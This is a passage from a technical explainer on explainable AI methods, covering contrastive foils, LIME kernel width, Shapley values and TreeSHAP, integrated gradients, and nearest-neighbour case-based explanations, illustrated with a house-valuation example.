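An interface can instead have users commit to an answer before they see the model's, and treat the user's answer as the foil. If the two agree, the system can give a short factual explanation or none. Buçinca and colleagues compared this approach with four others, including no AI help, in an experiment with 628 people. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, a 62-year-old retiree, wanted more muscle and flexibility. The AI recommended pilates, with the contrastive explanation that resistance training might build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility.

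Each participant did 14 tasks with or without the AI's help, then five more alone. The table shows the average number of those last five tasks they got right, adjusted for their scores on a test they took beforehand.

| What participants had seen | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| The AI's choice, with reasons for that choice only | 39% |
| A contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% |
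| A contrast with their own first answer | 43% |
| A contrast with the answer a typical person would give | 47% |

Buçinca and colleagues predicted the typical answer with a simple model trained on choices that other people had made without help. Participants who saw the AI's answer contrasted with this prediction learned significantly more than those who saw only the AI's reasons. Participants who saw it contrasted with their own first answer did not learn significantly more than those who saw only the reasons. The two contrastive groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that contrasting with a predicted answer is better for learning, but knowing the user's actual answer brought no clear advantage.

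Participants who were asked for a first answer also felt less competent and less free in their choices than those who saw a predicted foil. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people dislike receiving AI advice after they have decided, even though deciding first reduces overreliance (following a model's output when it is wrong). A forced guess also may not reflect a real expectation, because an owner with no idea whether the house counts as "high" will still pick a label if the form requires one.

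Predicting the foil avoids the extra step, but it requires data on what people expect, and an average can be wrong about an individual. The predicted foil was only marginally significantly better than a random one, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest that models fitted to each person might do better. Miller mentions eye gaze and gestures as possible clues, and Riveiro's slides include eye-tracking to predict the foil in a list of new studies.

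### Defaulting to the runner-up

A system that knows nothing about the user can assume they expected the model's second choice and use that as the foil. If the model has only two labels, the second choice is always the other label, and showing similar houses with the opposite label relies on this assumption. The explanation may still not answer the user's question, since an owner who is thinking of the neighbour's house doesn't want a general account of why the model chose "high" over "low".

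With more labels, the model's second choice may also differ from the outcome the user expected. Suppose a model gives a house a 50% chance of being "high", 45% "medium" and 5% "low". An explanation of why it chose "high" over "medium" might cite the quality score. But an owner who expected "low" needs to know about the living area, which made "low" unlikely. Buçinca and colleagues object to using the second choice as the foil because it reflects which outcomes are close in the model, not how people think about the task.

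A badly chosen foil can make a contrastive explanation leave out a reason that users want. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, a robot turned a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation covered only why it did not toss the pancake instead. The explanation omitted that the pancake was ready to turn, because readiness is a reason for both actions. Participants preferred the full explanation in this scenario, perhaps because few of them had expected a toss.

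A more cautious default is to treat the question as "why this and not anything else?" Lipton showed that answering it means giving every cause, which removes the advantage of a contrast. Winikoff's program does something similar when the user doesn't state a foil. It lists the possible alternatives and keeps every reason that bears on at least one of them. The resulting explanation is less likely to omit what the user wanted, but it can be long.

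### Stating what would surprise the user most

*Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to answer without identifying the foil. In its example, a household robot puts a birthday cake on the patio because the cake must stay cool but is too big for the fridge, and the patio is cold. If the owner asks why the cake is outside, the useful answer depends on what they don't know. They may not realise that the cake won't fit in the fridge, or they may know that but think the patio is warm.

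The robot would therefore keep a record of the facts and rules its owner has stated, observed or accepted. When the owner asks "why?", it would find the facts and rules behind its decision and state the one with the least support in that record. This can differ from the most important reason. For the Ames house, living area may have the longest bar, but the homeowner already knows the size. It could be more informative to say that the house has a quality score of 7 in the assessor's records.

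Spillner and colleagues acknowledge that several facts may have no support, that people change their minds, and that a disagreement can have more than one source. They designed the approach for systems that reason with explicit facts and rules, and they have not tested it on users. A black-box house model has no list of reasons to choose from, so feature scores or some other method would have to supply one. The approach would also need a history with each user, which a household robot can build up but a website that an owner visits once a year cannot. If explanations depend on what each person already knows, two owners of identical houses could receive different reasons for the same label. Spillner and colleagues accept that medical and legal uses may require the same explanation for everyone, and a property tax appeal is one such use.

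## Scoring the features behind one prediction

Every feature score comes from comparing the case with something else. LIME compares a house with thousands of altered copies and fits a simple model to the predictions. Shapley values compare it with a baseline and divide the difference between the two predictions among the features. Integrated gradients also need a baseline, and they work only when the model's gradients are available. Someone has to choose what to compare the house with, and that choice can change which feature gets the highest score.

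### LIME step by step

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain any classifier from its inputs and outputs alone. For the Ames house with 184 square metres of living area, the steps are:

1. Make several thousand altered copies of the house. One might have 150 square metres and one bathroom, another 210 square metres and a quality score of 5.
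2. Submit each copy to the model and record the probability it gives to "high".
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real house.
4. Fit a linear model to the recorded probabilities, so that errors on heavily weighted copies count most.
5. Read the linear model's coefficients as the feature scores.

The linear model is a surrogate for the black box on houses similar to this one. If its coefficient for living area is 0.002, each extra square metre raises the predicted probability of "high" by about 0.2 percentage points.

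Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where x is the house and f is the black box. The loss L adds up the squared differences between f and g over all the copies, after multiplying each by the copy's weight πₓ(z). The penalty Ω(g) grows with the surrogate's complexity. The weights come from an exponential kernel,

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

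where D is the distance between the house and the copy z, and σ is the kernel width. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and a copy twice as far away has a weight of 0.02. The width therefore sets the size of the neighbourhood that the surrogate describes.

In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues replace the penalty with a limit of K features. Finding the best K features takes too long, so they choose K features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the linear model to those features.

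For text, the altered copies are the original with some words deleted, and the surrogate's inputs are 1 for each word kept and 0 for each word deleted. Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* explains why a classifier labelled the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" as spam. In the copies shown, the probability of spam is 0.99 when "channel!" is present and 0.17 when it is missing, whichever other words remain, so LIME gives "channel!" a large positive coefficient.

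Ribeiro and colleagues used the same procedure to find a fault that could not be seen from a classifier's accuracy. The classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right 94% of the time on test data. The explanation of one prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

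For data in tables, the standard LIME package draws 5,000 samples by default and centres them on the average of the data, not on the case, according to its documentation. Molnar considers this centring problematic, but points out that it makes samples with a different prediction more likely, so the surrogate has something to learn from. The package also sorts each numerical feature into quartiles, and the surrogate's only input for that feature is whether a sample falls in the same quartile as the house. With these settings, the living-area coefficient estimates how much the probability of "high" differs between houses in this house's size quartile and houses outside it, rather than the change per square metre.

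Some samples are also unrealistic, because the software draws each feature separately. For example, it can produce a 60-square-metre house with four bathrooms, and the surrogate then learns partly from the model's prediction for that house. LEAFAGE, covered in a later section, fits its local model to real training examples instead.

### How the width changes the answer

A function with one feature shows how much depends on the width. Let f(x) = x³ and explain the prediction at x = 0, where the function is flat and its gradient is zero. Fit a straight line to the function over the interval from −r to r, giving every point the same weight. By symmetry the line passes through zero, and its least-squares slope is the average of x · x³ divided by the average of x²:

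slope = (r⁴/5) / (r²/3) = 0.6r²

The slope is 0.006 for r = 0.1, which makes the feature seem not to matter, but 2.4 for r = 2, which makes it seem to matter a great deal. Weighting evenly spread points with LIME's kernel instead gives a slope of 1.5σ², which also grows with the square of the width.

A slope near zero is right for a tiny change, and 2.4 is a fair summary of the trend for changes of up to 2 in either direction. For the house, the width determines whether the coefficient describes the effect of one more square metre or of 50 more.

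A good fit does not show that the width is right either. The usual measure of fit, R², is the share of the variation in the predictions that the line reproduces. For x³, R² is 0.84 at every value of r, whether the slope is 0.006 or 2.4.

Tests on real data show the same sensitivity. *s-LIME* (2022) explains the predictions of a random forest, a large set of decision trees, trained on a standard dataset about wine. With a width of 0.1, LIME gave every feature a score of zero. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the features' ranking. The zeros can occur without a software fault, because a decision tree's output is constant between its thresholds and a small enough neighbourhood can contain no change to explain.

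The software's default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, which is about 1.68 for the five-feature house model. Molnar knows of no justification for the 0.75 and shows an example in which changing the width turns a positive effect into a negative one. The chapter's advice is to try several widths and see whether the explanations make sense. This is a weak safeguard, because a person who keeps the explanation that makes sense may be choosing one that is plausible but doesn't reflect how the model made its prediction.

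In an experiment with one feature, *OptiLIME* (2020) found that a wider neighbourhood made the linear fit worse but made the scores more stable from one run to the next. Taking more samples also reduces the variation between runs. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that the scores settle around a fixed value as the number of samples grows, but this value depends on the neighbourhood's width. A user who gets the same scores twice with 100,000 samples has therefore ruled out bad luck in the sampling, but a different width could still give different scores.

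Later work has not produced an agreed rule for choosing the width. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) reports that smaller widths recovered the known structure of its simulated data more clearly, but that no criterion is widely accepted for real data, whose structure is unknown. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists the width, the unrealistic samples and the variation between runs as limitations of LIME.

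Another approach is to keep the default width but replace the linear surrogate with one that can curve. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) does this and finds significantly lower error than LIME's on every dataset and classifier tested. The new method also samples the neighbourhood differently, so the curve may not account for all of the improvement. A curved surrogate has no single coefficient per feature, which makes it harder to show as a bar chart.

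### Dividing a difference in price

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper in game theory by Lloyd Shapley on dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. To explain a prediction, the features take the place of the players, and the payoff is the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Suppose a model values houses by size and quality only, in thousands of dollars:

| | Poor quality | Good quality |
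|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 120 |
| Large | 150 | 230 |

The large, good house is worth 130 more than the small, poor one. We can divide the 130 between size and quality by starting with the small, poor house and changing one feature at a time. If size changes first, it adds 50, and quality then adds 80. If quality changes first, it adds 20, and size then adds 110. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over both. Size gets (50 + 110) / 2 = 80 and quality gets (80 + 20) / 2 = 50.

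The average may look like an arbitrary compromise, but it follows from four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the whole difference, here 130.
- Symmetry: two features that always make the same contribution get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the prediction gets zero.
- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two.

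We can see why these axioms leave only one answer by writing the price of 230 as a sum of parts. The small, poor house is worth 100. On its own, being large adds 50 and being good adds 20, and being both adds another 60. By additivity, we can divide each part separately. The dummy and efficiency axioms give the whole 50 to size and the whole 20 to quality. The last 60 appears only when the house is both large and good, so symmetry requires an even split. Size therefore gets 50 + 30 = 80, and quality gets 20 + 30 = 50. The same argument works for any number of features, because any set of predictions breaks down into parts of this kind.

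With d features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every subset S of the other features. The term v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S have this house's values, so the last bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i also takes this house's value. The factorial factor is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. The formula uses subsets because there are fewer of them than orders. The five features of the Ames model have 120 orders but only 32 subsets.

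Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought Shapley values and LIME into one framework, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They consider explanations that consist of a starting value plus a score for each feature present, and they set three requirements. The starting value and scores must add up to the prediction, and absent features must score zero. The third requirement, consistency, is that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. Only Shapley values meet all three requirements. LIME's explanations have the same additive form, but with its usual settings they can fail to add up to the prediction or violate consistency.

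The proof assumes that v(S) is already defined. Most models cannot make a prediction from living area alone, so someone has to choose values for the absent features. Sarpong and Commey stress that the axioms do not determine this choice.

A Shapley value also measures something different from a LIME coefficient. Suppose a linear model adds $1,000 for each square metre, and the average house has 184 square metres. The coefficient for living area is $1,000 for every house. If the average house is the baseline, the Shapley value is the coefficient times the difference between the house's living area and the average. It is zero for a house of 184 square metres, which an owner could wrongly take to mean that the model ignores size.

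### What the baseline decides

The scores of 80 and 50 explain why the large, good house is worth more than the baseline, a small, poor house. An owner may want to compare it with a different house. If the baseline is a large, poor house worth 150, the difference to explain is only 80. The two houses are the same size, so size gets 0 and quality gets the full 80. The scores change even though the model and the house being explained stay the same.

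Software often uses a set of background houses instead of one baseline. It then averages the scores over all the comparisons, as in the last row of this table:

| Baseline for the large, good house | Baseline price | Score for size | Score for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, poor | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Large, poor | 150 | 0 | 80 |
| Small, good | 120 | 110 | 0 |
| All four kinds in equal numbers | 150 | 47.5 | 32.5 |

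The large, poor house and the mixed background both have a baseline price of 150, but they give opposite rankings. Readers therefore need to know which house or houses the baseline price stands for, as well as the price itself, which a bar chart might show beside the scores.

Choosing the baseline is therefore a practical way to answer a contrastive question. If an owner asks why their house is worth more than the neighbour's, the neighbour's house is the foil and can serve as the baseline. Using the county average instead compares the house with a typical one. That can suit a standard notice to every owner, but it combines comparisons in which the same feature may raise the value relative to some houses and lower it relative to others.

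### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Five features give 32 subsets, and 20 give more than a million. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP gets around this with a regression much like LIME's. It switches subsets of the features on and off, fills in the switched-off features from background houses, and fits a linear model to the average predictions. The weight of a subset that keeps k of the d features is

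(d − 1) / (C(d, k) × k × (d − k))

where C(d, k) is the number of subsets of that size. With five features, a subset that keeps one or four of them has a weight of 0.2, and a subset that keeps two or three has a weight of 0.067. The empty and the full subset have infinite weight, which means that the linear model has to match them exactly. LIME's kernel favours copies close to the original, whereas this one gives equal weight to keeping one feature and to removing one.

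For the two-feature house and the small, poor baseline, the exact matches fix the starting value at 100 and the sum of the scores at 130. Size alone adds 50 and quality alone adds 20, for a total of 70, which is 60 too low. The two subsets have equal weight, so the best fit adds 30 to each score, which again gives 80 for size and 50 for quality. Lundberg and Lee prove that the regression recovers the Shapley values for any number of features if it includes every subset. With many features, KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the subsets, so its scores are estimates that can differ between runs.

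For models made of decision trees, such as the one in Cook County, TreeSHAP avoids the sampling. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) introduced the algorithm, which follows all subsets down a tree at once and tracks what share of them reaches each leaf. The number of steps grows with T × L × D², for T trees with L leaves each and depth D. A model with 1,000 trees, 32 leaves per tree and a depth of 5 needs on the order of 800,000 steps, however many features it has.

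A later version, called interventional TreeSHAP, compares the house with one background house at a time. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains why this is fast. Consider all the hybrids that take some features from the house and the rest from the baseline. In the example, a hybrid reaches the "large, poor" leaf only if it takes its size from the large, good house and its quality from the small, poor one. The leaf's value therefore counts in favour of size and against quality. With two features, each leaf adds or subtracts half its value:

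| Leaf | Value | Added to size | Added to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, good | 230 | +115 | +115 |
| Large, poor | 150 | +75 | −75 |
| Small, good | 120 | −60 | +60 |
| Small, poor | 100 | −50 | −50 |
| Total | | 80 | 50 |

The algorithm visits each leaf once, without listing the subsets. Researchers are still making tree explanations faster. In *QuadraSHAP* (2026), the number of calculations per leaf depends on how many different features the path to that leaf tests, not on the model's total number of features.

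### Features that go together

In some places, large houses tend to have better finishes, so size and quality are correlated. When a Shapley calculation includes a house's size but leaves out its quality, the software can fill in the quality in two ways. Marginal (or interventional) Shapley values use the quality of any background house, whatever its size, which breaks the correlation. Conditional Shapley values keep the correlation by using the quality typical of houses that size. The two methods agree when the features are independent.

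Suppose that half the houses in the data are small and poor, the other half are large and good, and no other kind exists. Three models could value both kinds correctly and still differ on houses that nobody has seen. The table gives each model's scores for the large, good house, with size first:

| Model | Unseen large, poor house | Unseen small, good house | Breaking the correlation | Keeping the correlation |
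|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 150 | 120 | 40 and 25 | 32.5 and 32.5 |
| Values any large house highly | 220 | 120 | 57.5 and 7.5 | 32.5 and 32.5 |
| Does not use quality | 230 | 100 | 65 and 0 | 32.5 and 32.5 |

The last column shows the main objection to keeping the correlation. The third model does not use quality, but quality gets half the credit because knowing the quality reveals the size. ProPublica's model of COMPAS raised the same problem. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats how the methods fill in absent features as a basic distinction between them.

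The column for breaking the correlation, by contrast, distinguishes the three models, but only by using their predicted prices for houses that do not exist. Those prices may be wrong, because the training data contains no such houses. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots the inputs that this approach requires for two correlated features, and some of them lie well outside the training data. The scores then depend partly on how the model extrapolates.

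In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for breaking the correlations between features. They distinguish observing that a feature has some value from setting it to that value. A user can enter a new quality score without changing the size, and the model will still compute a price. They treat removing a feature from a prediction as this kind of intervention on the input. Lundberg and Lee had kept the correlations in their definition of SHAP, then assumed independent features to simplify the calculation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the simplification was right and the definition was wrong, so later attempts to improve SHAP by restoring the correlations made it worse.

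Others want to keep the correlations, at least for some purposes. Sarpong and Commey cite Aas, Jullum and Løland, who worked on risk management and objected that impossible inputs can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores. Keeping the correlations is harder, however, because it requires estimating how all the features vary together. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) describes this as a hard problem in general, especially with many features or a mix of numbers and categories.

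The same paper describes another approach, in which scores follow causes in the world. Building an extension may lead an owner to add a bathroom, but adding a bathroom doesn't necessarily enlarge the house. Scores that reflect this difference require at least a partial ordering of which features affect which. They would be more useful to an owner deciding what to build than to one checking how the model used the recorded data.

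*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the choice depends on the question, with the correlation broken for questions about the model and kept for questions about relationships in the data. On that view, an owner contesting an assessment needs it broken, because the dispute is about how the assessor's model used the record. A researcher studying what makes houses expensive may prefer to keep it. Sarpong and Commey recommend interventional TreeSHAP as the default for tabular data, along with a discussion of conditional values when the correlation is built into the data, such as when one column is calculated from another.

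The name "TreeSHAP" can refer to more than one approach. The original algorithm is path-dependent. When a tree tests an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that went that way. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) describes this as an imperfect attempt to keep the correlations between features. It also notes that interventional TreeSHAP, the software's default when the paper appeared, depends only on the model's inputs and outputs.

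The path-dependent scores also depend on the shape of the tree. Suppose now that 45% of houses are small and poor, 45% are large and good, and 5% are of each mixed kind. Two trees give every house its price from the original example, but one tests size first and the other tests quality first. The scores for the large, good house are:

| Calculation | Size | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation broken (interventional TreeSHAP), either tree | 41.5 | 26.5 |
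| Correlation kept exactly, either tree | 35.5 | 32.5 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, size tested first | 57.5 | 10.5 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, quality tested first | 19.5 | 48.5 |

The two trees make identical predictions, but the path-dependent scores rank a different feature as more important in each tree. An owner would have no way to notice this, because all four pairs of scores add up to 68.

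### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients offer another way to divide the difference between a prediction and the baseline prediction when the model's gradients are available, as they are to the developer of a neural network. The method averages each feature's gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the case x, then multiplies it by the change in that feature: φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα. Software usually approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps. The scores add up to the difference between the two predictions, which is not guaranteed when only the gradient at x is used. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1. The gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034, so the feature looks irrelevant, but integrated gradients give it a score of 0.993. The baseline matters as much as it does for Shapley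 values. Many programs use all zeros by default, which for the Ames model would mean a house with no floor area built in the year 0. The method does not suit the Cook County model, because a decision tree's output changes in steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

### What to report beside a score

Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey ends with a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes feature scores. They offer it as a proposal, not as an agreed standard. Four of the choices it covers can each change the ranking of the features in the examples above or decide whether a second person could reproduce it:

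| Choice | Possible entry for the house model |
|---|---|
| Output scale | Predicted price in dollars |
| Baseline | 1,000 houses drawn at random from the training data, with correlations broken |
| Width, for LIME | 1.68, with the scores at half and twice that width for comparison |
| Sample count, for LIME and KernelSHAP | 5,000, with the random seed and the spread over ten runs |

Feature scores depend on the scale of the model's output, which is easy to overlook. In the two-feature example, size scores 80 and quality 50 when the output is a price. Suppose the model instead outputs 1 for "high" and 0 for "low", with the threshold at 200. Only the large, good house is then "high", so size and quality each get half the credit. If the threshold is 140, the large, poor house is "high" too, so size gets all the credit. Scores can also differ between probabilities and log-odds, since a step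 from 98% to 99% is small in probability but large in log-odds.

The checklist has an item for the perturbation distribution, which it describes as defining locality. LIME's kernel width belongs under that item, though the checklist doesn't name it. The checklist also has items for defining the features and for stating whether the displayed scores are signed or absolute. A chart of absolute scores would hide that Cook County's score for building area was negative. Other items cover the axioms a method satisfies, tests of the scores (described in a later section), and known weaknesses that apply to the case.

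Sarpong and Commey's sample entry for a credit model shows that such a report can be short. It lists 14 features, a background of 1,000 cases and an exact calculation with interventional TreeSHAP, and it includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. A researcher with the model and the data could repeat the calculation from this entry, but an applicant would need the baseline in ordinary words, such as "compared with 1,000 people who applied before you", to make much sense of a score.

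## Choosing similar training examples to show

Someone has to decide what counts as similar before an explanation can list similar houses, and that decision can change every house on the list. This is true even though the list looks less technical than a chart of feature scores.

### The argument for real cases

Case-based reasoning is a branch of AI that solves a new problem by finding similar past cases and reusing or adapting their solutions. An estate agent does this when pricing a house from recent sales nearby. In *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, Nugent and Cunningham (2005) proposed having a black box make the prediction and searching for similar past cases to support it.

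The usual alternative at the time was to fit readable rules or a decision tree to the black box's outputs. Nugent and Cunningham object that such a surrogate has to become complicated to stay accurate. They cite a result in which a surrogate kept only 60% of the improvement from combining several models. A past case is equally easy to read however complicated the model is. It is also a fact, so an owner who doubts a rule about bathrooms cannot easily doubt that a particular house sold for a particular price. They add that people in some fields naturally explain by analogy. They also cite a 2003 experiment on predicting whether drinkers were over the legal limit, in which participants found cases more convincing than rules.

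This is an argument that cases justify a prediction well, which is different from showing how the model made it. A recent house sale is good evidence about the market, but it explains the model's prediction for another house only if the model treats the two houses alike.

A similar case can also mislead readers about how its features affect the prediction. Nugent and Cunningham tested their system on a neural network that predicted blood alcohol levels. The network predicted a level of 26 for a man who had drunk 9.9 units over 200 minutes, and the search found a man with a level of 21 who had drunk 9.6 units over 270 minutes. A reader might not know whether the extra 70 minutes should raise or lower the level, so the system added a sentence stating that the longer time and the smaller amount both lowered the second man's level. Nugent and Cunningham judged the result convincing but did not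 test it on users.

### Raw distance

A nearest-neighbour method, often written k-NN, finds the k closest cases and predicts from their labels. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (Chen and Shah, 2018), a survey of these methods, describes "near" as depending on the choice of features to represent each case and the choice of distance between cases.

The simplest way to measure the distance between two houses is to subtract their values for each feature, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. The result depends on the units. Suppose one past sale matches the Ames house except that it is 8 square metres smaller, and another matches except that it is 10 years older. If area is measured in square metres, the distances are 8 and 10, so the smaller house is nearer. If area is measured in square feet, the first distance becomes 86, so the older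 house is nearer.

Dividing each feature by its typical spread removes the effect of units, but it also makes every feature count equally. The search will reject a good match because it has an extra bedroom, even if the model doesn't use the number of bedrooms.

### Distance weighted by what the model uses

Nugent and Cunningham's solution was to take the weights from the black box. Their system fitted a local linear model around the case, much as LIME did 11 years later. The size of each coefficient then became that feature's weight in the search. One way to write such a distance between a past sale x and the house q is

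d(x, q) = √( Σ |wᵢ| (xᵢ − qᵢ)² )

where wᵢ is the weight of feature i. Suppose the features are on a common scale and the model relies mostly on living area, with a weight of 0.9 against 0.1 for age:

| | Difference in area | Difference in age | Unweighted distance | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Sale B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.34 |

Applying the weights changes the nearer sale from Sale A to Sale B. A later section describes how LEAFAGE also relies on a local linear model.

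Computing the weights separately for each case matters when a feature is important for only some cases. In Nugent and Cunningham's linear model for a person who had drunk nothing, only the amount of alcohol affected the prediction, and body weight and meals correctly had no effect.

The weights also have LIME's problems. If the neighbourhood is so narrow that LIME gives every feature a weight of zero, the distance between any two houses is zero. Even good weights describe the model only near the house being explained, and the nearest sale may be in a region where the model uses the features differently.

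Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, addressed this by comparing cases by their features' contributions to the prediction. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its value times its weight. In a neural network, they estimated contributions with methods such as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes the output score back through the network to the inputs. They did this for the case being explained and for every training case. Two houses are then close if the same features contribute similar amounts to both predictions.

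Kenny and Keane call this arrangement a twin-system. The network and the nearest-neighbour search run on the same data. The network makes the predictions, and the search provides the explanations. To compare distance measures, Kenny and Keane also used the search to make predictions and counted how often these matched the network's on test cases.

| What the search compared | Agreement on seven tabular datasets | Agreement in five image tests |
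|---|---|---|
| Unweighted features (for images, the network's internal activations) | 91.1% | 84.9% |
| Features weighted by a local linear model | 93.3% | Not tested |
| Contributions from DeepLIFT | 99.0% | 99.6% |

These high percentages measure only how often the search gives the same labels as the network. Some agreement is to be expected when a network has a single output, because the contributions add up to roughly that output, so two cases with matching contributions must have similar predictions. Kenny and Keane also removed training cases that the network had misclassified, which raised agreement for every method without changing their ranking much. They acknowledge that agreement does not show whether the retrieved cases are good explanations.

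### Distance inside the network

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a new list of numbers, called activations. These lists are the network's internal representations. Two photographs with very different pixels can have similar representations if the network has learned to treat them alike, so it is natural to look for similar training examples by comparing representations.

In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) find the 75 training examples whose representations are closest to a new input's at each layer of a network. They count how many of these neighbours have labels that differ from a candidate prediction, then compare that count with the counts for labelled examples kept out of training. A prediction gets a low credibility score if many neighbours have different labels. When a network trained on handwritten digits was given pictures of letters, its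 average confidence was 33%, while average credibility was 6%. Users can therefore see from the neighbours when the training data offers little support for a prediction.

The neighbours are harder to interpret as explanations. Papernot and McDaniel examined a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a well-known image model had labelled "basketball". Earlier researchers had used it to illustrate a possible bias related to skin colour. The photograph's ten nearest neighbours with the label "basketball" showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a similar-looking ball in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket", and the neighbours became white tennis players on green lawns, many dressed in white.

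They conjecture that the ball contributed to the first prediction, and the crop supports this because changing the input also changed the label. The neighbours alone could not have shown this, because the players shared a ball, a pose, clothing and often a skin colour with Obama, and a viewer could pick any of these as the reason.

Activations can also include information that the network computes but barely uses for the predicted class. In *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) therefore multiply each activation by the weight of its connection to that class. This favours neighbours that have the same predicted class and whose features have similar importance to the prediction. A later section covers randomisation tests, which check whether a similarity measure depends at all on what the model has learned.

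### Which neighbours to show

Even with a good distance measure, the nearest case isn't always the most informative. The table gives three choices for the 184-square-metre Ames house, using invented sales that are otherwise identical to it.

| Example shown | Sale | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest with the same label | 186 square metres, "high" | The model gives a very similar house the same label |
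| Same label, closer to the decision boundary | 165 square metres, "high" | Even a much smaller house is "high" |
| Nearest with the other label | 150 square metres, "low" | A smaller living area can change the label |

The second choice is the strongest argument for "high", provided that the model never values a house less for being larger. Nugent and Cunningham report that Doyle and colleagues made this point in 2004 and proposed showing cases that lie between the query and the boundary. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson recount in *Cases are King* that participants in a later test by Doyle and colleagues favoured such cases for decisions about admitting children with bronchiolitis, a lung infection, but not for blood alcohol or for a third medical task.

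Researchers call the nearest case with a different label the nearest unlike neighbour. A system can use it as a counterfactual, answering "why not 'low'?" with a real house. But that house may differ from the owner's in many features. Keane and colleagues describe a method that looks for two past cases that have different labels but differ in at most two features, then makes the same changes to the case being explained. The resulting counterfactual is easier to read, but it describes a constructed house instead of one that was sold.

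Gates and colleagues tested whether it helps to show the unlike neighbour, the nearest case with the opposite result. Their 89 participants each saw 12 predictions of whether someone leaving a pub was over the drink-driving limit. Some explanations showed only the most similar case, others added a table or text about the similarities, and others added the unlike neighbour. Participants rated how good and convincing each explanation was, and how much they would trust the system's future decisions.

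Adding the opposite case lowered the ratings. Explanations that included it scored 0.3 to 0.4 points lower on all three five-point scales than those with a similarity table. They were also significantly less convincing than the most similar case alone, and led to less trust.

Those results don't show that the opposite case is a worse explanation. About half of the system's predictions were wrong, and nobody told the participants which ones, so an explanation that made them less convinced may have helped them more. Gates and colleagues did not measure whether participants could spot the errors. They report that Doyle's study found the opposite case useful when people considered a recommendation incorrect, though it had little effect overall. About 90% of their own participants had a background in science or technology, and most people already have opinions about blood alcohol.

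A designer also has to decide how many examples to show. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, say it is an open question whether three neighbours are better than one. The five nearest houses might all be near-copies from one development, and then the last four would add almost nothing. A designer can instead pick each new example to be close to the case but different from those already chosen. This shows more of the range of houses that the model labels "high", but the added houses match the case less closely.

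### The true label and the model's label

The model may assign a training example a different label from its recorded one. Suppose the model labels the five training houses most similar to an owner's "high", but two of them sold for low prices. Showing only the model's labels would suggest that the prediction is reliable. If the owner saw only the recorded labels, the model would seem to treat similar houses inconsistently. Showing both reveals that the model makes mistakes on houses like the owner's.

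Recorded labels can also show where an error came from. Kenny and Keane's network misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the three nearest training images were all labelled 0 but looked like sixes. Most people can read digits, so they can understand the mistake when they see the images with their labels. But a homeowner looking at the recorded price of an unfamiliar house cannot tell whether it is typical or a clerical error.

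### Showing typical examples to people without expertise

Ford and Keane studied readers who cannot judge the examples for themselves. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, used handwritten digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India, and recruited native English speakers. Their method shows examples that are typical of the class the model predicted. It works as follows:

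1. Run LIME on 1,000 training images of each digit to find the patches of the image that matter most.
2. Keep the patches that recur, and discard those that have little effect on the model's confidence across the class.
3. Remove near-duplicates, leaving a small set of patches for each digit (seven in the experiments).
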